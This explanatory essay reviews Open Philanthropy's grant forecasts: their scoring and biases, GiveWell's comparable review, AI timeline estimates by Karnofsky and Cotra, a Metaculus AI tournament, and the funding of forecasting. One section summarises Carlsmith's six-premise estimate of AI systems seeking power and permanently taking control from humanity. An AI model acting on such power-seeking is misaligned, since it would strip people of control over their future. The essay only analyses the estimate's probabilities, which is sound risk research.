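The person who wrote a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true. Prieto acknowledged that investigators might, perhaps subconsciously, pick easy questions or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favor. Some forecasts were about Open Philanthropy's own choices, such as an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. An investigator who helps make that decision can influence the outcome.

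Prieto saw several obstacles to using independent scorers. Many forecasts concern details that only the investigator and the grantee know, much of the information is confidential, and outsiders who kept asking grantees for answers could damage their relationship with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could still have asked a colleague to check a random sample of scores against the investigator's notes, which would have avoided most of these problems.

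Another commenter worried that investigators would avoid forecasts about the most important parts of a grant, where a mistake would be more embarrassing. If so, the results would reveal little about the judgments that mattered. He proposed that someone else read the write-up and choose the questions. Prieto worried instead that investigators might not spend extra time on crucial questions, because the Brier score penalises a mistake on a trivial question just as much. Open Philanthropy was already testing whether other people could suggest questions, but he thought it was too early to judge the results and that the method would be hard to expand.

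Staff also wrote nearly all of their forecasts about good outcomes. Only 2% were about bad ones, too few for Prieto to conclude whether staff were too optimistic. The table is somewhat reassuring, because the probabilities staff gave were, on the whole, not much higher than the share of forecasts that came true, except for confident predictions of success. One reader suggested that investigators may sometimes have raised these to make a grant look more attractive.

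The 487 overdue forecasts are another possible source of bias. Most belonged to active grants that might be renewed, and Open Philanthropy waited for the renewal before asking for scores. These grants may differ from the rest, perhaps because they were going better. The overdue forecasts would need an average score of about 0.30, much worse than guessing, to bring the overall score up to 0.25. That seems unlikely, but they could still change the calibration curve. Staff were asking investigators to add end dates to the 57 forecasts that lacked them.

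Prieto also warned that he had formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, and preferred to call them "narrative speculations".

### Longer horizons and repeated practice

About half of the forecasts had time horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. This was surprising, because accuracy fell as horizons lengthened in the Good Judgment Project and, to a lesser extent, on Metaculus.

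Prieto's main explanation was that investigators choose what to forecast. They may avoid distant questions that look hopeless and keep those that depend on a well-understood process. For example, predicting whether a research project will produce a certain finding may be as hard for a two-year project as for a four-year one. Forecasts with longer horizons scored better on PredictionBook, a site where users choose their own questions, but worse in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set them. Prieto suggested testing the explanation with data from Hypermind, a platform whose clients commission the questions. Because staff chose their own questions, the finding is weak evidence that they could forecast an arbitrary event four years away, and almost no evidence about events decades away.

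Muehlhauser also reported in his slides that the forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improving through practice was one of his reasons for making them. Practice may still have helped, since the questions may have become harder and new staff may have joined, but the result is disappointing and suggests that logging and scoring forecasts may not be enough to improve them.

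### Whether the forecasts affected grants

A reader asked Prieto how the forecasts affected grant decisions. He replied that he was "not sure" and would defer to the people who made them, but he imagined forecasts were one piece of evidence among others.

Doubts inside the organisation appeared more openly in the slides. Some staff did not find writing predictions valuable, because they saw little connection with decisions and because the questions that are easiest to score precisely are often not the most relevant. Prieto suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on forecasts about single grants and more on broad strategic questions. He was also "very scared" of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people try to do well on it. If Open Philanthropy rewarded low Brier scores, investigators could get them by predicting things that were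 nearly certain.

This makes it harder to use the scores to improve grantmaking. As long as forecasts have little influence on decisions, investigators have little reason to spend more than a few minutes on them. Giving forecasts more influence would also give investigators more reason to choose easy questions, unless someone else chose and scored the questions.

### GiveWell's review and later results

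GiveWell began recording forecasts at about the same time as Open Philanthropy. Its smaller review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The pattern was similar to Open Philanthropy's. Events that staff considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they considered likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell called its score "reasonable" but did not give a Brier score, so nobody can compare its resolution with Open Philanthropy's.

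GiveWell learned more from the practical problems than from the score. Staff and grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take. Some forecasts were about GiveWell's own future analyses, which it had not finished by the due date. In January 2022, for example, it funded chlorine dispensers for safe drinking water through the charity Evidence Action. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. By then it did not have enough new data to update the estimate, so it could not score the forecast on time.

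GiveWell planned to train its researchers and repeat the review every year. It also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, where outsiders could forecast them too. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. Inviting outside forecasts is closer to Tetlock's outside benchmark than anything in Prieto's review, and it was easier for GiveWell because it already published its grant forecasts.

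Neither organisation appears to have published later forecast scores. GiveWell has since published "lookbacks", which compare what past grants achieved with what it had expected. For example, it found that a 2023 grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about as cost-effective as it had first estimated. These reviews examine a grant's impact directly, which a Brier score cannot do, but they cover few grants and do not test whether the probabilities staff assign are reliable.

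A new forecasting team took over Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that the team would occasionally publish findings like Prieto's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026, but it says its grantmakers still often predict the outcomes of grants.

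## What carried over into work on AI risk and timelines

In May 2016, Karnofsky published Open Philanthropy's best-known AI forecast, which gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This was five months before Muehlhauser's post about the organization's plan to improve forecasting, so the forecast did not result from the calibration app or the scoring of grant forecasts.

### How Karnofsky reached 10%

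Karnofsky looked first at surveys. In the one he considered most useful, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20-year period. But he gave such surveys little weight because he thought most people answered them without much thought. Trends in computing power did not help much either, because a computer with the processing power of a brain may still lack its abilities.

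Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with three junior AI researchers who were also close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not, and considered how researchers might solve each one. Three other researchers later joined them. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined views pointed to a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample, and he did not expect undocumented conversations to convince readers.

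The estimate affected how much priority Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk. Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would have worked on AI risk even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, but would have given it lower priority. Staff time was then scarcer than money, and with a 10% chance, he thought the stakes justified giving AI risk more senior staff time than any other cause received that year.

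Nobody can score this estimate the way Prieto scored hundreds of grant forecasts. "At least 10%" is a minimum, so a forecaster who believed the chance was 60% could also endorse it. Even an exact figure could be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one person says 10% and another says 30%. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, that favors the 30% forecast by three to one. If it doesn't, that favors the 10% forecast by only nine to seven, which is very weak evidence.

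### Forecasts in the early AI grants

Grants offered a better chance to test staff judgment about AI, but few of the early write-ups include a numerical forecast. One exception is the write-up for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy helped launch the center in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, so the center would probably have needed other donors to reach $2 million.

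Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the outcome. It renewed its support in 2021 with a grant now listed at $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The renewal suggests the center had a good reputation but does not show what the center was spending in 2018.

When Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 in 2016 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser's former employer, it wrote only that there was "a strong chance" of renewal the next year. It did renew, with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. A main reason it gave for increasing its support sooner than expected was an outside machine learning researcher's very positive review of one of MIRI's results. The prediction was right, but it can't be given a Brier score because it included no numerical probability,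 and staff were predicting their own decision.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed by its papers without much more discussion than they had time for, and most were not. But MIRI expected this whether or not it had made real progress, so the reviewers' reaction was poor evidence of whether it had.

The largest of these early grants, $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, also had no published probability. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived early. OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies, but without a number it is hard to say how much credit the forecast deserves. Staff also wrote that predicting or planning ten or more years ahead was very hard. They saw this as a reason to work closely with an organization that could matter in many futures, rather than bet on one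 line of research.

Open Philanthropy likewise published follow-up questions but no forecasts for its 2016 grant to the economist Robin Hanson for a study of AI scenarios. Staff kept some forecasts private, possibly including some about these grants.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Karnofsky's estimate would be easier to trust if people had a good record with forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such a record and commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but learned little from either.

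Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the researchers found for the true figure disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

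Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration. Muehlhauser usually had no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts with, so he could not tell whether the questions had been easy. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Few studies could show which methods had made forecasts better.

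Tetlock's research avoided most of these problems but covered shorter periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. His earlier study of political experts included forecasts of up to 25 years, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in that study declined less than he had assumed, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years. Tetlock and colleagues published longer-range results in 2023, in which specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range skill may therefore depend heavily on the subject, and neither of these subjects is much like AI.

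Muehlhauser was also unsure how far any of this applied to Open Philanthropy. Many of its staff had done several hours of calibration training, which few if any of Tetlock's experts had probably done. This is the clearest published sign that staff took up the training he had planned in 2016. But they wrote their questions quickly and often imprecisely, because the things that mattered most to a grant were too hard to define. He planned to keep making long-range forecasts and learn from them as they came due.

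### The Metaculus tournament

Shorter-range questions about AI could provide evidence sooner. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts on 111 such questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. It also paid the forecasting platform Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament. Open Philanthropy names Muehlhauser, the person behind the 2016 plan, as the investigator for that contract, one of the few direct links between him and later work on AI timelines.

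By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that Metaculus's combined forecast had only narrowly beaten chance. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero. The AI questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have put less effort into them.

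To test for bias, Prieto checked where each true value fell within the range Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, the truth should fall above the predicted median about as often as below it. Over all the questions there was no sign of bias, but that was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

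The benchmark result is the most informative, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Still, forecasts in an earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament, whose participants included AI safety experts, showed no bias in either direction.

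Questions that took about two years to resolve were not clearly harder than those that took less than one. This is mildly encouraging, but it is almost no evidence about forecasts over 20 years. The tournament may also have had little practical effect. In a comment on the launch announcement by Tereick (2024), one participant guessed that the tournament had significantly improved almost no important decisions.

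### Cotra's distribution over dates

Open Philanthropy's later reports on AI replaced Karnofsky's single figure with explicit models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system. She did not know how much computation that would take, so she made several estimates based on comparisons with biology. The low end was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. The high end was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on the computation needed to train a neural network that could do as much as a brain.

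Cotra then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how much less of it would be needed as algorithms improved. If 30% of her probability lay on computation requirements that developers could meet by a given year, the model gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by then. Repeating this for every year produced a distribution over dates with a median of about 2050.

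In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036, the date in Karnofsky's forecast, from about 15% to 35%. In late 2023 she gave a median of 13 years for a slightly different milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In early 2026 she wrote that the predictions she had made that January about AI's programming ability already looked much too conservative.

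These revisions all went in the same direction. Good forecasts should not drift predictably, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. A few revisions could go the same way by chance, but these fit the tournament's finding that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

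| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
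| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account. If power-seeking systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, AI is harder to control than most people expect, and the fifth probability should reflect that. A long list of premises can also produce a low answer because people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, and it leaves out other routes to the same disaster. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

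Open Philanthropy later had superforecasters review the argument, much as Tetlock had suggested testing its specialists against outsiders. In 2023 the 21 reviewers' median estimates implied a risk of about 1%. Superforecasters were also less worried than specialists in a separate 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Their good record on geopolitical questions over a few months is some reason to take the lower figures seriously, but it doesn't show who is better at forecasting a new technology over decades.

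Numbers like these can make guesses seem more precise than they are. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises his final estimate from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2%. Few people could defend their probabilities for such premises to within ten points.

In 2016, Karnofsky distinguished probabilities based on "sheer guesswork" from those based on an investigation that would be hard to improve on. He listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems. He also gave a chance of 5% or less to other developments that might have seemed just as likely before he investigated, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. So he wasn't giving 10% to every ambitious idea, though that doesn't show 10% was right. The case for Carlsmith's numbers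 is similar. Critics can identify the premise they reject and work out how much it affects his estimate, which they couldn't do if he had only called the risk "small but serious".

No published evidence shows that calibration training or the scores of grant forecasts shaped either report. Both reports give explicit probabilities and divide a hard question into easier ones, as Muehlhauser had recommended, but in May 2016 Karnofsky had already described dividing questions this way as generally accepted practice. The documented links between the forecasting work and the AI work involve Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2019 review and investigated the Hypermind contract. His AI governance team also handled Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants until Open Philanthropy created a separate program.

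### Forecasting as a cause to fund

That program began in 2024 with two full-time staff, Tereick and Prieto. They ran the internal forecasts and made grants meant to improve important decisions elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy paid for some of its forecasting work out of its AI budget. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, run by a research group that Tetlock co-founded. According to Open Philanthropy, the same group received $150,000 to bring together people who disagreed about existential risk from AI and find out why they disagreed. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records another $532,400 for tournaments between language models and human forecasters.

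The separate program did not last long. It had planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding the program down and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Neither the update nor the closure notice gives a reason.

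Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argued in 2026 that effective altruist donors should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. He said other causes had results such as hens freed from cages or malaria deaths prevented, but he knew of little evidence that forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions. He thought people had built platforms first and looked for uses later, and kept going partly because forecasting is fun.

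The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, declaring his interest. He shared many of these concerns, but said that his group's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, though most of the details were confidential. His best public example was the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. The funder told his group that this had helped to inspire its call for better benchmarks. The forecasts did influence a decision about what research to fund, but he did not show that the decision had led to better results. On the public evidence, Abramovitch had the stronger case.

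The chief executive also acknowledged that most forecasters seemed to have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities, and that superforecasters had often done so too. It was less clear how well they had predicted AI's effects on society. He thought it was useful to know about the underestimation, but that it would be much more helpful to identify which experts to trust, as his group was trying to do. Until it succeeds, someone who plans around the average forecast risks preparing too late.

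Another commenter noticed that nearly all of the chief executive's examples concerned AI, and argued that forecasting should therefore compete for money with other work on AI safety. The chief executive broadly agreed. Forecasting grants that go through Coefficient Giving's AI fund now compete with that work.
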